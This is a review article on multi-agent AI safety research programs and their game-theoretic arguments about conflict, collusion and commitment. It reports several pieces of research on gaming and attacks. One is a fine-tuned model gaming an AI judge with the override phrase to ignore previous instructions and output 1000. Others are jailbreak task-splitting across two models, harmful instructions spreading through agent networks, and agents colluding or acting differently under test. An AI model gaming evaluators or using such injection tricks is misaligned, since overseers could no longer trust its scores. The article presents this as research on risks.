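# Research programs on multi-agent AI safety at labs, nonprofits and universities since 2024

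## What multi-agent risk is, and who studied it before agents spread

Multi-agent risk is the risk that AI systems cause harm by interacting with one another, even when each system does what its owner wants. Most AI safety researchers study one system at a time, testing whether it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests, or deceives the people who oversee it. Since about 2020, a small number of organisations, which has grown since 2024, have argued that some failures would remain even if every system did well on those tests, because these failures arise from interactions between systems.

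An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes actions to pursue a goal over many steps, with little human direction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use both terms in much the same way in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, though they acknowledge that the line between an agent and an ordinary AI system is not always clear.

The risk from interacting agents depends heavily on how many principals (the people or organizations that agents act for) are involved. A software company may run a team of three agents, one that plans, one that writes code and one that tests it. This team has a single principal. The company sets every goal, can read every message and can switch the whole system off, so if the team fails, the company has the authority to fix it. When the company's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's sales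 agent, no one controls both agents. Neither company can read the other's instructions or retrain the other's agent, and each has its own idea of a good result. The programs described here mainly study such multi-principal systems, in which interacting agents act for different principals.

### Two faithful agents and a bad result

Suppose two manufacturers, A and B, buy the same scarce component from one supplier, and each leaves the ordering to an agent. Each agent can order what its factory needs or pad the order to be safe. If neither pads, both factories run on time and each company gains 3 (in tens of thousands of dollars, say). If only one pads, its company sells the surplus at a shortage price and gains 5, while the other company runs out of parts and gains nothing. If both pad, the supplier rations both companies, deliveries arrive late, and each company gains 1. In the table, A's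 gain comes first.

| | B orders what it needs | B pads its order |
|---|---|---|
| **A orders what it needs** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A pads its order** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's agent does not know what B's agent will do, but padding earns more either way. If B's order is modest, padding earns A 5 and restraint earns 3. If B's order is padded, padding earns A 1 and restraint earns nothing. B's agent reasons the same way, so both agents pad, and each company ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. Neither agent has a bug or has misread its instructions, and each company could review its own agent's records and find that the agent had made the right choice.

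Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Its only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices where neither side gains by changing its own choice alone, is for both to pad. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives a general test for a social dilemma between two players. R is what each player gets when both show restraint, P is what each gets when neither does, T is what a lone defector gets, and S is what the defector's victim gets. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if either T − R, which Clifton calls greed, or P − S, which he calls fear, is positive. The purchasing agents' game meets all of these conditions, with a greed of 2 and a fear of 1.

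Better alignment, in the usual sense of making an agent do what its principal wants, would not fix this, because a more obedient agent would pad more dependably. This is the main argument for treating multi-agent risk as a separate subject. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning each agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

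Companies faced this kind of problem long before AI, and they also found ways out of it, because a buyer who will meet the same rival next month has a reason to behave this month. Clifton himself warns that simple games leave out private information, long negotiations and the chance to monitor the other side. AI changes the situation partly by making bad behavior easier. A person who can't decide where to eat might book two tables, but an AI assistant, in an example from Hammond and colleagues, could book one at every restaurant in town within minutes and cancel the rest later.

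Small changes to the table produce other failures. If the supplier charges 3 to any company that takes more parts than it uses, the lone padder's gain falls from 5 to 2. The other figures stay the same, because two rationed companies have no surplus to pay for. An honest order is now the best reply to an honest order, earning 3 rather than 2, but padding is still the best reply to padding, earning 1 rather than 0. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, a good one in which both companies order honestly and a poor one in which both pad. An agent that expects its rival to pad will steer both companies into the poor one.

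Miscoordination in the strict sense means that agents with the same goal fail to reach it together. Suppose the two companies share a delivery truck, and each gains 3 if their agents book the same day and nothing otherwise. Either Monday or Tuesday would work, but two agents that choose at random without communicating will pick different days half the time. One message would solve the problem, so Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating.

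They are less hopeful about conflict, which covers any outcome in a mixed-motive setting (where interests partly agree and partly clash) that is worse for all the parties than one they could have agreed on. The two padded orders count as conflict in this sense. More capable agents may make such outcomes worse, because greater capability doesn't remove the clash of interests.

Collusion is cooperation at a third party's expense. Suppose the two companies' payoffs are the same as in the first table, but their agents now choose between a low bid and a high bid for a supplier's stock. When both bid high, each company gains 1 and the supplier gains 6. When both bid low, each company gains 3 and the supplier gains nothing. The good outcome in the first table is now a buyers' cartel, which gains the companies 4 in total and loses the supplier 6. The agents may form it without being instructed to,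 by learning that low bids are profitable when the rival also bids low. The companies' payoffs alone don't show whether their cooperation is welcome, because they leave out its effect on others.

### Three agendas in one year

Computer scientists studied interacting programs for decades before the subject became a safety question. They simulated societies of simple agents in the 1970s and 1980s, and later built systems for auctions, trading and disaster response. In 2020, three documents, each written for a different reason, turned the subject towards the dangers and benefits of far more powerful AI.

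Clifton wrote the first for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that works to reduce s-risks (risks of suffering on a very large scale). In a preface posted in December 2019, the Center argued that strategic threats by powerful AI agents, or by people with AI help, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. For a threat to work, the threatened outcome has to be unpleasant, and sometimes the threatener carries it out.

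Clifton borrowed from political scientists who study why rational states go to war when war wastes resources they could have divided. He used an example from the political scientist Robert Powell to show the weakness of one traditional answer, that some stakes cannot be divided. Two countries want a territory worth *d* to each. The first would win a war with probability *p*, and each would lose *c* by fighting. War is then worth *pd* − *c* to the first country and (1 − *p*)*d* − *c* to the second. If both trust a simulator in which the first country wins a fraction *p* of runs, they can instead let a single run decide who gets the territory. Their expected shares are then *pd* and (1 − *p*)*d*, so each does better by *c* than it would in a war.

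Two better explanations for costly conflict remain. The sides may hold private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or they may be unable to bind themselves to a deal. Both problems look different for AI systems, which might let others inspect their code, rewrite themselves so that they have to keep a promise, and model their counterparts far better than governments model each other. Clifton did not assume that these abilities would only be beneficial, since an agent that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat.

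In a comment under the agenda's preface, a reviewer for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, immediately raised an objection that has never quite gone away. The reviewer agreed that the work made sense for people who put s-risks far above everything else. For others, the reviewer expected more from research on a single AI system that does not care about people, a failure that seemed both more likely and easier to address technically.

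Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, started from the risk of human extinction. They classify cases by the number of humans delegating, then the number of AI systems they delegate to. "Single/single" means one person or institution and one system, and "multi/multi" means several of each. Safety researchers had mostly worked on single/single delegation, but Critch and Krueger doubted that the world would stay single/single for long, a view they called the multiplicity thesis. They argued that once somebody can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share of the control and the creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups will try to build their own.

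Critch and Krueger set out two views on whether anyone has to prepare for these risks in advance. Optimists can point to the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer 14 years after scientists discovered the harm. Pessimists can point to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which grew out of the trading algorithms of competing firms. Critch and Krueger decline to say who is right and argue for preparing as a precaution. The crash seems the closer fit, because a response that takes 14 years, though quick for a treaty, is too slow for a failure that is over in minutes.

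The third document, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), gave the field its name. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues at Oxford, DeepMind and the University of Waterloo started from what people and machines could gain by cooperating. They described alignment as a "vertical" problem, between a human and the machine that serves them, and cooperation as a "horizontal" one, between parties whose wishes all count. Researchers in cooperative AI take each party's preferences as given and leave it to alignment researchers to get a machine's preferences right.

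Dafoe and colleagues also thought that machine learning research had focused on the wrong games. Its famous multi-agent successes (chess, go, two-player poker, StarCraft) were in contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. Such contests are unusual. Two players with two choices each can face 144 distinct games, counting only how the players rank the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority of these contain some common interest. Yet when Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers by keyword, they found that around 10 to 15 percent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 percent in economics papers. They acknowledge that a keyword count is a rough measure, but the gap is wide.

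They proposed to build four things: understanding of other agents, communication, commitment and institutions. Any of these could have helped the purchasing agents. A's agent might have predicted B's order, sent B's agent a credible message, or committed in advance to a modest order. The supplier's surcharge is a small example of an institution. The paper also warns that agents can use the same skills to exclude or coerce others.

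Dafoe and five co-authors made the case again in a commentary in *Nature* on 4 May 2021. The University of Waterloo summarised it as a call for AI researchers to work with psychologists, lawyers, economists and others who study cooperation. The commentary also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with an initial $15 million from a Swiss nonprofit, the Center on Emerging Risk Research. According to its *Announcements*, the foundation made its first major grant to a new laboratory under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon University.

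These groups have always been closely connected. In March 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk cited the other two agendas as evidence that more cooperative AI is worth having regardless of one's views on s-risks. The foundation's 2025 report lists Clifton as an author affiliated with both organisations, and three people who co-wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* also contributed to the report. Agreement among the programs is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected groups would be.

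### What changed between 2024 and 2026

In 2020 the powerful agents in these agendas were hypothetical, and the learning agents that researchers could test mostly operated in small games. Language models changed this, because an agent built on one can read and write ordinary language and use tools, and so can deal with agents it never trained with. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues still called groups of advanced agents relatively rare, though some already traded assets worth millions of dollars or recommended actions to military commanders. They also reported that methods by which simple learning agents come to reward each other for cooperating had not yet transferred in any real way to language-model agents. By mid-2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research proposals issued jointly with Google DeepMind and three other funders, described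 systems of agents from different principals as beginning to emerge on shared digital infrastructure, but noted that most agents that worked together still belonged to teams under one principal. The funders have an interest in the subject's importance, so the second observation is more believable than the first. In 2026 multi-principal systems existed but were new, and much of the research was still preparation for them.

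The table lists the main programs. It follows the summaries in the Cooperative AI Foundation call for what DeepMind and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, think goes wrong. The entry for the Center on Long-Term Risk covers one of the two agendas in the center's *Research* overview; the other is about the personas that language models take on.

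| Organisation | Type | What it thinks goes wrong | What it proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | Charity and grant-maker | Individually safe agents miscoordinate, fight or collude | Tests and safeguards for groups of agents |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Research nonprofit | Bargaining between powerful AIs ends in catastrophic conflict | Changes to bargaining that leave no party worse off |
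| Google DeepMind | Company laboratory | General intelligence emerges from a network of narrower agents | Agent markets partly separate from the human economy |
| Centre for the Governance of AI and similar institutes | Policy research | Nobody can tell who answers for an agent | Agent IDs and shared infrastructure |
| ARIA | Government funder | Agents lack secure ways to make agreements | Contracts between agents without intermediaries |
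| Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon and other university groups | Academic research | Existing game theory fits advanced agents poorly | New theory and experiments on cooperation |

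## The Cooperative AI Foundation: failures that arise between agents

The Cooperative AI Foundation made its fullest case for studying failures between agents in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, its first technical report, published in February 2025. Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, wrote it with 43 co-authors from universities, AI companies and nonprofits. The report leaves out risks that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, so it does not discuss how to align one system with its principal. Hammond and colleagues criticize developers for testing AI systems alone when the systems will soon interact with one another.

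In *New Report*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of the publication, Hammond acknowledged that most of the dynamics he and his co-authors described had not yet emerged. He argued for starting early because large numbers of interacting agents would soon be normal, and because researchers still lacked methods for assessing how likely or severe the risks were.

### Why incentives come first

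Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. When agents that should cooperate fail to, the failure is miscoordination if they share a goal and conflict if they don't. Collusion is cooperation that people did not want, and it can occur between AI systems meant to check one another as well as between rival traders. They leave out the case where people want agents with completely opposed goals to cooperate, because neither agent could gain except at the other's expense.

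Distinguishing these failures matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Agents with a shared goal have no reason to lie to each other, so one can announce what it will do and the others can plan around it. When agents have different goals, the announcement may be a bluff. This is why the paper's hope that miscoordination will ease does not extend to conflict or collusion.

Agents share a goal here only if they succeed or fail together, as members of a team competing for a prize do. Two agents that each want a prize only one can win do not share a goal. A single principal can give several agents an identical goal, but different principals rarely want exactly the same thing, so the paper's definition also covers goals that are nearly identical. Two self-driving cars may have different owners, for example, but both owners would lose far more in a collision than either could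 gain from a risky overtaking manoeuvre.

The paper includes a small original experiment on miscoordination on the road. It used two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, each fine-tuned (trained further) on specialised examples. One copy learned American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. In each simulation, an ambulance came up from behind on a two-lane road. A separate model, GPT-4 Vision, described the scene in words, and each driving model then chose a move, such as changing lane or keeping its speed. The fine-tuned pair blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5 percent), compared with 2 of 40 (5 percent) for ordinary copies of GPT-3.5.

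The design almost guaranteed this result, because the researchers taught the two models contradictory rules and gave them no way to agree on one beforehand. The experiment shows what happens when conventions clash but doesn't measure how often they will. The researchers call it a simple experiment that may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control.

For conflict, they rely on other researchers' experiments. In a test called GovSim, Piatti and colleagues (2024) had 15 language models manage shared resources: a lake to fish, a common pasture to graze and industrial pollution to limit. Each agent gains by taking more, but the resource collapses if they all take too much. Even with the most advanced models, the resource survived only 54 percent of the time.

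The best evidence of collusion comes from petrol stations, and it is stronger than any simulation because drivers paid the prices. From 2017, many German stations adopted software that sets prices using data on past prices, competitors and the weather. Assad and colleagues (2020) found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28 percent in markets with two competing sellers, and by 9 percent across all markets with some competition. However, higher margins are only indirect evidence of how the programs behaved, and pricing software is much simpler than a language-model agent.

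### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors, by which they mean mechanisms that can lead to miscoordination, conflict or collusion largely regardless of the agents' goals.

An information asymmetry exists when one agent has relevant information that another lacks. Suppose a supplier's agent can provide a part at a cost of 4 and does not know whether the part is worth 6 or 10 to the buyer, which are equally likely. At a price of 6, the part always sells and the supplier earns 2. At a price of 10, it sells half the time for a profit of 6, which averages to 3. The supplier's agent therefore asks for 10, and half the time the two sides miss a trade that would have benefited both. The buyer's agent could say that the part is worth only 6, but it would say the same if the part were worth 10. More capable agents may not solve this problem, because it comes from their incentives.

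Private information also gives agents an incentive to deceive. Shearer and colleagues (2023) trained a trading agent to maximise profit in a simulated market using reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. The agent learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, which misled other traders about market conditions.

Network effects arise because whatever passes between agents can change or spread on the way. In an experiment described in "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI", GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions, with answers, about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 answered the questions and GPT-4 marked its answers. About 96 percent were correct at the start and fewer than 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. The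 report presents this as evidence that AI networks can spread falsehoods and bias. But a rewrite that omitted a fact would also lead to a wrong answer, and the test didn't measure bias. The report also gives no comparison with human editors, who might lose as much over eight rewrites.

Attackers can exploit networks of agents. Gu and colleagues (2024) showed that a single manipulated image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents, in a number of steps that grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, reaching a million agents would take about 20 steps, and reaching two million would take one more. Such attacks are more dangerous when most agents run on the same few models, because the agents share weaknesses.

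Selection pressures work more slowly, as developers and users keep the agents that perform well and drop the rest. If good performance means beating a rival, an agent can succeed by harming the rival as well as by helping its principal. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had populations of agents play a repeated social dilemma over many generations, and later agents could inherit successful strategies. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time throughout. Those built on GPT-4 began at around 70 percent and declined, and those built on Google's Gemini were often below 60 percent. Because the effect differed between models, it is hard to predict how competition will change agents in general.

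"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" uses the term "destabilising dynamics" for the instability that can arise when agents keep adapting to each other. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. As a made-up example, suppose one seller's program always charges 25 percent more than its rival, and the rival's program always charges 1 percent less than the first seller. Every round multiplies the price by 1.25 × 0.99, or about 1.24, so a $50 book passes $24 million after 62 rounds. Either rule would be harmless against a seller with a fixed price.

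Feedback of this kind did more damage in the 2010 flash crash, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Researchers later concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market but did not cause it, so the crash is better evidence that software can amplify a shock than that it can create one.

Problems of commitment and trust include the two dangers that Clifton had described. Agents may miss deals if they have no way to bind themselves, and binding commitments can make their threats believable. The report's example of such a threat is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", an automated system that the Soviet Union built to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Perimeter could deter an enemy because nobody could easily call it off, but this also would have made a false alarm very hard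 to correct. The report warns that principals may hand similar decisions to AI agents, since a threat is less credible if a human can still intervene. This is an argument by analogy, because Perimeter followed a fixed procedure and could not negotiate.

Emergent agency, in which a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has, is the most speculative of the seven. No single termite can build a mound, but a colony can, and an observer who assumes the colony is trying to build one will predict its behavior well. The authors attribute goals to groups of AI agents only in this practical sense. They imagine moderation bots on a social network that each only increase engagement or filter out unwanted content, but together push users' political views in one direction. They say they know of no collective agency among advanced AI agents, and of none in simpler systems that poses an obvious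 risk.

Multi-agent security covers attacks that require several agents. Jones and colleagues (2024) combined a capable model that had strict safeguards with a weaker model that had few. An attacker can split up a malicious task, giving the capable model the difficult steps that look innocent and the weaker model the easy steps that are plainly harmful. When the researchers asked for code with security holes, each model alone succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. Claude 3 Opus and a jailbroken Llama 2 70B (a Meta model with its safeguards bypassed) together succeeded 43 percent of the time.

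The paper's own security experiment examined a common proposal for keeping powerful AI safe, which is to have one AI system check the work of another. GPT-4 wrote 120 short documents, in styles ranging from newspaper articles to Reddit posts, which mentioned that certain phrases can manipulate language models. One such phrase tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and output 1000. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the documents and then instructed it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When told that another language model would score the reviews, it used the trick successfully about 4 percent of the time, and the scorer, Llama 2 13B Chat, awarded 1000 on a scale of 0 to 10. When told that a human would score them, it never tried the trick.

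When asked for the lowest possible score instead, the model adapted the trick and got −1000, although its training documents contained no such example. When the researchers trained it further with the scorer's marks as its reward, its attempts quickly became more frequent. They call these attacks unprompted, which is fair with respect to the task instructions, but they had put the method into the training documents. The result is evidence that a model will sometimes use a trick it has read about, but not that it would invent one. This matters because real training data is full of such tricks.

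### What the claims rest on

Of the 13 case studies, three are the authors' own experiments and seven are experiments by other researchers. The other three cover events outside the laboratory (German petrol prices, the flash crash and automated weapons), and none involved agents built on language models.

The experiments are more convincing about specific weaknesses, such as malicious instructions spreading between agents or an attacker combining two models' abilities, than about how agents will usually behave, because an attacker needs a method to work only some of the time. Claims about the largest harms depend mostly on argument. For example, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight simulated nations and found some escalation with all five models they tested, but nobody knows how well such a simulation predicts a real crisis.

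The models in the paper's own experiments, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are also old, partly because the foundation and Apart Research, another research organisation, generated some of the case studies at a hackathon in 2023. The mechanisms may well apply to newer agents, but the percentages probably won't.

### What the authors recommended

The report mainly calls for better evaluation. Hammond and colleagues want developers to test models in groups, to see whether several agents can get around safeguards that stop one, and to run open-ended simulations in which unexpected behavior can develop. They also want researchers to check whether any of these tests predict what happens after deployment. One obstacle is that testing how one company's agent deals with another's requires both companies to take part, and each may worry about its trade secrets. The report suggests that governments could help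 arrange such tests, for instance through their AI safety institutes.

The proposed mitigations are further from use. They include methods by which agents reward each other for cooperating, secure protocols for messages between agents, and ways to keep networks stable when some members are hostile. Several ideas come from finance, where regulators already use circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. These ideas are not always borrowed carefully. The chapter on collusion cites Cartea and colleagues (2022) as showing that a larger minimum price step can obstruct collusion between trading algorithms, but the chapter on governance cites the same paper for the idea that a smaller step may reduce the incentive to collude. A regulator would have to check the original paper to see which is right.

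For governments, the report recommends research funding, agent IDs, possible limits on the riskiest systems, and new kinds of documentation. Developers usually document one model at a time, which doesn't show how many other services would fail if that model failed. "Ecosystem graphs" would show this by mapping how datasets, models and applications depend on one another. The foundation's *New Memo* introduces a 2026 memo on governance, based on a workshop it held with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

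Liability is harder to settle, because a court may find that nobody is liable if neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended a harm or should have expected it. If several agents contributed, the court also has to divide the blame. Joint and several liability, under which a victim can claim the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, could help with the division, but it would not help a victim who cannot establish that anyone was responsible.

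### Overlaps, gaps and the lack of a ranking

"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" describes its seven risk factors as neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. For example, private information might start a conflict, feedback might escalate it, and a lack of trust might then prevent a truce. When Hammond presented the draft in December 2023, his list also included problems with training data. The published version drops that factor and covers the bad habits that models pick up from human data in its discussion of selection pressures. The list is a set of useful headings and does not follow from a single theory.

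People can disagree about which of the three failure modes a case belongs to, because the modes depend on whether cooperation is desirable as well as on the agents' goals. If the two companies' agents both bid low for the supplier's stock, the supplier will call it collusion. If the arrangement breaks down and both bid high, each company earns 1 instead of 3, which the companies could call conflict, though the supplier is much better off. Several case studies, including the flash crash and the manipulated image, fit none of the three modes. In those cases the harm comes from the agents' weaknesses rather than from skilful pursuit of their goals.

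Other researchers have used the scheme loosely. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites the seven risk factors but divides multi-agent risks into collusion, cascading failures, information leakage, emergent harmful behavior and coordination failures. This list mixes outcomes with mechanisms and has no separate category for conflict between agents with different goals, the most distinctive part of the foundation's case.

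*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* does not rank the risks by likelihood or severity. Its overview table lists 33 ways harm could arise and 40 research directions, and it leaves future evaluations to determine which risks matter most. It comes closest to a ranking when it describes military uses as perhaps the most worrying examples of conflict and treats miscoordination as mainly a near-term problem. Going no further was honest given how little evidence there was, but it leaves a funder or regulator with little help in deciding where to begin.

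Their optimism about miscoordination may have been premature. *CooperBench* (2026) found that AI agents working together performed much worse than a single agent given the same total workload. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found that language-model agents could fail to cooperate even when an agent could help another at no disadvantage to itself. Neither result rules out improvement as models advance, but fluent language has not solved the problem by itself.

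The evidence so far better supports the warning about conflict. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defected in one-off social dilemmas, whether or not they could reason before answering.

### From games to the properties of agents

Cecilia Tilli, the foundation's associate director for research and grants, doubts that experiments with such games can show how advanced agents will behave in the real world. She writes in the foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* that simple games are too unlike real situations, while in complicated ones it is hard to tell a cooperative agent from one that merely reasons well. Language models also respond to wording that does not affect the payoffs, probably have the prisoner's dilemma in their training data, and sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test.

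Tilli's most important objection is that an agent may cooperate because it is incompetent. A purchasing agent that fails to notice it could gain by padding its orders will order honestly, and a tester may record it as cooperative. A more capable replacement would notice and start padding them. Her criticism applies to some of the foundation's own evidence, since she lists GovSim among the experiments that use classic cooperation problems.

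Tilli proposes to study the properties that make an agent cooperate or fight, and lists 27 of them in five clusters, based on a workshop at the foundation's 2025 summer retreat. Researchers would measure to what extent an agent has a given property, and separately test how that property affects the results when agents interact. GovSim is useful for the second step. In it, Piatti and colleagues found that agents managed shared resources more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

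| Cluster | Some of the properties | A question for testers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic motivations | Altruism, spite, patience | How much less does the agent value a reward that comes later? |
| Models of itself and others | Theory of mind, judging whom to trust | Can it predict how another agent will respond? |
| Communication and commitment | Credibility, deception, coercion | Does it keep a promise that has become costly? |
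| Norms | Compliance, punishing rule-breakers | Does it follow the norms that it recognises? |
| Strategy | Goal-directedness, exploitability | Does it look for changes that leave nobody worse off? |

In the example of the two purchasing agents, a single property could decide the outcome. Suppose they order parts every month, and each orders honestly until the other pads, then pads forever. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent gives to next month's gain relative to this month's. If both stay honest, each earns 3 a month, worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). An agent that pads now gets 5 this month and 1 in every later month, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. A tester could therefore predict whether honest ordering would be stable from the agents' patience, δ, alone.

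That prediction fails if the agents have what Tilli calls positional preferences. Suppose each agent cares only about its lead over the other. Each then gets 0 if both orders are honest or both are padded, and 5 if it pads its order while its rival is honest. No amount of patience makes honesty worthwhile. Tilli raises this difficulty when she asks whether a neglected or badly defined property would make earlier analysis obsolete. She would keep the simulations, but use them to check predictions about agents with known properties rather than to grade the agents.

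*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) addresses the narrowness of simple games differently, by measuring how well an agent achieves mutual gains across many settings and with many different partners. This variety makes a good score less likely to depend on one familiar game. However, the measure explains less about why an agent cooperated, which is what Tilli wants to know.

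Tilli also distinguishes between capabilities (what an agent can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). An agent may be able to deceive but rarely do so. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks in its research priorities for ways to define and measure propensities such as vengefulness, spite or a preference for a particular idea of fairness. It notes that some of these can help or harm depending on the context. For example, a readiness to punish can deter cheating or prolong a feud.

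Propensities are hard to study now because current models get most of theirs from training to be helpful and harmless. Tilli accepts that these propensities probably reveal little about future agents with other purposes. Her approach therefore has the same problem she finds in game experiments, though its findings about causes may stay useful for longer than any one model's score. She wants researchers to track how these properties change as agents become more goal-directed and harder to exploit.

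*Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* (2026), the version for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, separates properties that researchers can observe in one agent alone from those that appear only in relation to other agents. If many important properties are of the second kind, tests of single agents can't replace tests of groups.

Chandler Smith and Qi Guo, staff members at the Cooperative AI Foundation, study how well AI agents can persuade, deceive and coerce each other, three abilities on Tilli's list. The foundation has scheduled a seminar on their work for 5 November 2026. It also supports research on agents' environments, such as Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, which sets out a program for comparing mechanisms that would make cooperation the rational choice, so that designers would not have to depend on an agent's good character.

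## The Center on Long-Term Risk: preventing catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs

The Cooperative AI Foundation studies failures between agents at every scale, from a blocked ambulance to a war, while the Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity, concentrates on the worst ones. The center works to reduce s-risks, which it defines, following Althaus and Gloor (2016), as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". The definition covers an AI that keeps enormous numbers of beings in misery, but not one that causes extinction by killing everyone quickly.

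The center's researchers worry most about suffering that one AI deliberately causes during a conflict with another, for instance by carrying out a threat. If an AI cares about human welfare, a rival that wants a concession from it has a reason to threaten humans. Aligning the first AI with human values doesn't remove this danger, and may even be the reason the rival threatens humans.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the center published in April 2026, DiGiovanni expects that AIs advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably find ways to avoid one without outside help. He argues that the stakes are still large enough to justify raising the odds further. His argument depends on how bad a conflict between these AIs would be and on whether a few researchers can make it less likely, and nobody can yet measure either.

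### Why capable agents might still fight

Clifton's 2020 agenda traced costly conflict to private information and the inability to make binding promises. The center's later work concentrates on a third cause, incompatible demands from the two sides.

Suppose two principals each send an agent to divide 100 between them. Each agent can demand 60 or settle for 40. If only one demands 60, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both settle for 40, they split the remaining 20 and end with 50 each. If both demand 60, they fight, which destroys 80 and leaves each principal with 10.

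| | B demands 60 | B settles for 40 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 60** | 10, 10 | 60, 40 |
| **A settles for 40** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

Game theorists call this game Chicken. Each agent does best to settle if the other demands 60, and to demand 60 if the other settles. One of them has to give way, but the payoffs in the table don't determine which.

Greater intelligence may not determine how an AI bargains. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that there may be no single rational way to bargain. Even extremely capable agents may start from different assumptions, or take different shortcuts when a full calculation would take too long. An AI might also become powerful without being good at avoiding failed bargains.

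If each agent is confident that the other will give way, no fixed division appeals to both, because each already expects 60. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds that asking the agents what they expect may not help, because an agent can gain by claiming to expect 60 whether or not it does.

Better ways of making promises could increase the danger of conflict. DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either notices the clash. Each could instead promise to back down if it sees an incompatible demand. But a rival that can read this promise has an incentive to make a high demand, so both may keep their demands unconditional.

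### Making the clash less destructive

The center's main proposal, the safe Pareto improvement, is meant to limit the damage if agents clash. It is a change to how delegated agents bargain that leaves no principal worse off, however the agents would have bargained by default. Principals can therefore recognise one without predicting what would otherwise have happened, which they may need to do for an ordinary Pareto improvement. The idea grew out of unpublished work that Caspar Oesterheld did at the center in 2016.

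In the division of 100, the principals could agree to settle any clash by a trusted simulation of the fight and to abide by its result. Suppose this destroys 40 instead of 80, so that each principal gets 30 instead of 10. The principals also instruct their agents to bargain exactly as if a clash still left each of them only 10. The three peaceful outcomes stay the same. Both principals gain 20 if their agents would have clashed and nothing changes otherwise, and neither principal has to know which case it is in.

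*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) works out how principals could give such an instruction. In its example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil under it. Each chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert or yield it. Aliceland's payoff is listed first.

| | Army, demand | Army, yield | No army, demand | No army, yield |
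|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Army, demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Army, yield** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **No army, demand** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **No army, yield** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts. Having an army is better than having none, whatever the other country does, so the commissions will consider only the four outcomes at the top left. One of those outcomes is war, which gives each country −3. The parliaments can't tell how likely war is, because they don't know how the commissions will decide who should yield.

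But they can jointly forbid both commissions from raising an army and tell them to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same four payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. Where they would have gone to war, both now demand the desert unarmed, which is actually worth 1 to each side. The other three outcomes are worth the same as before.

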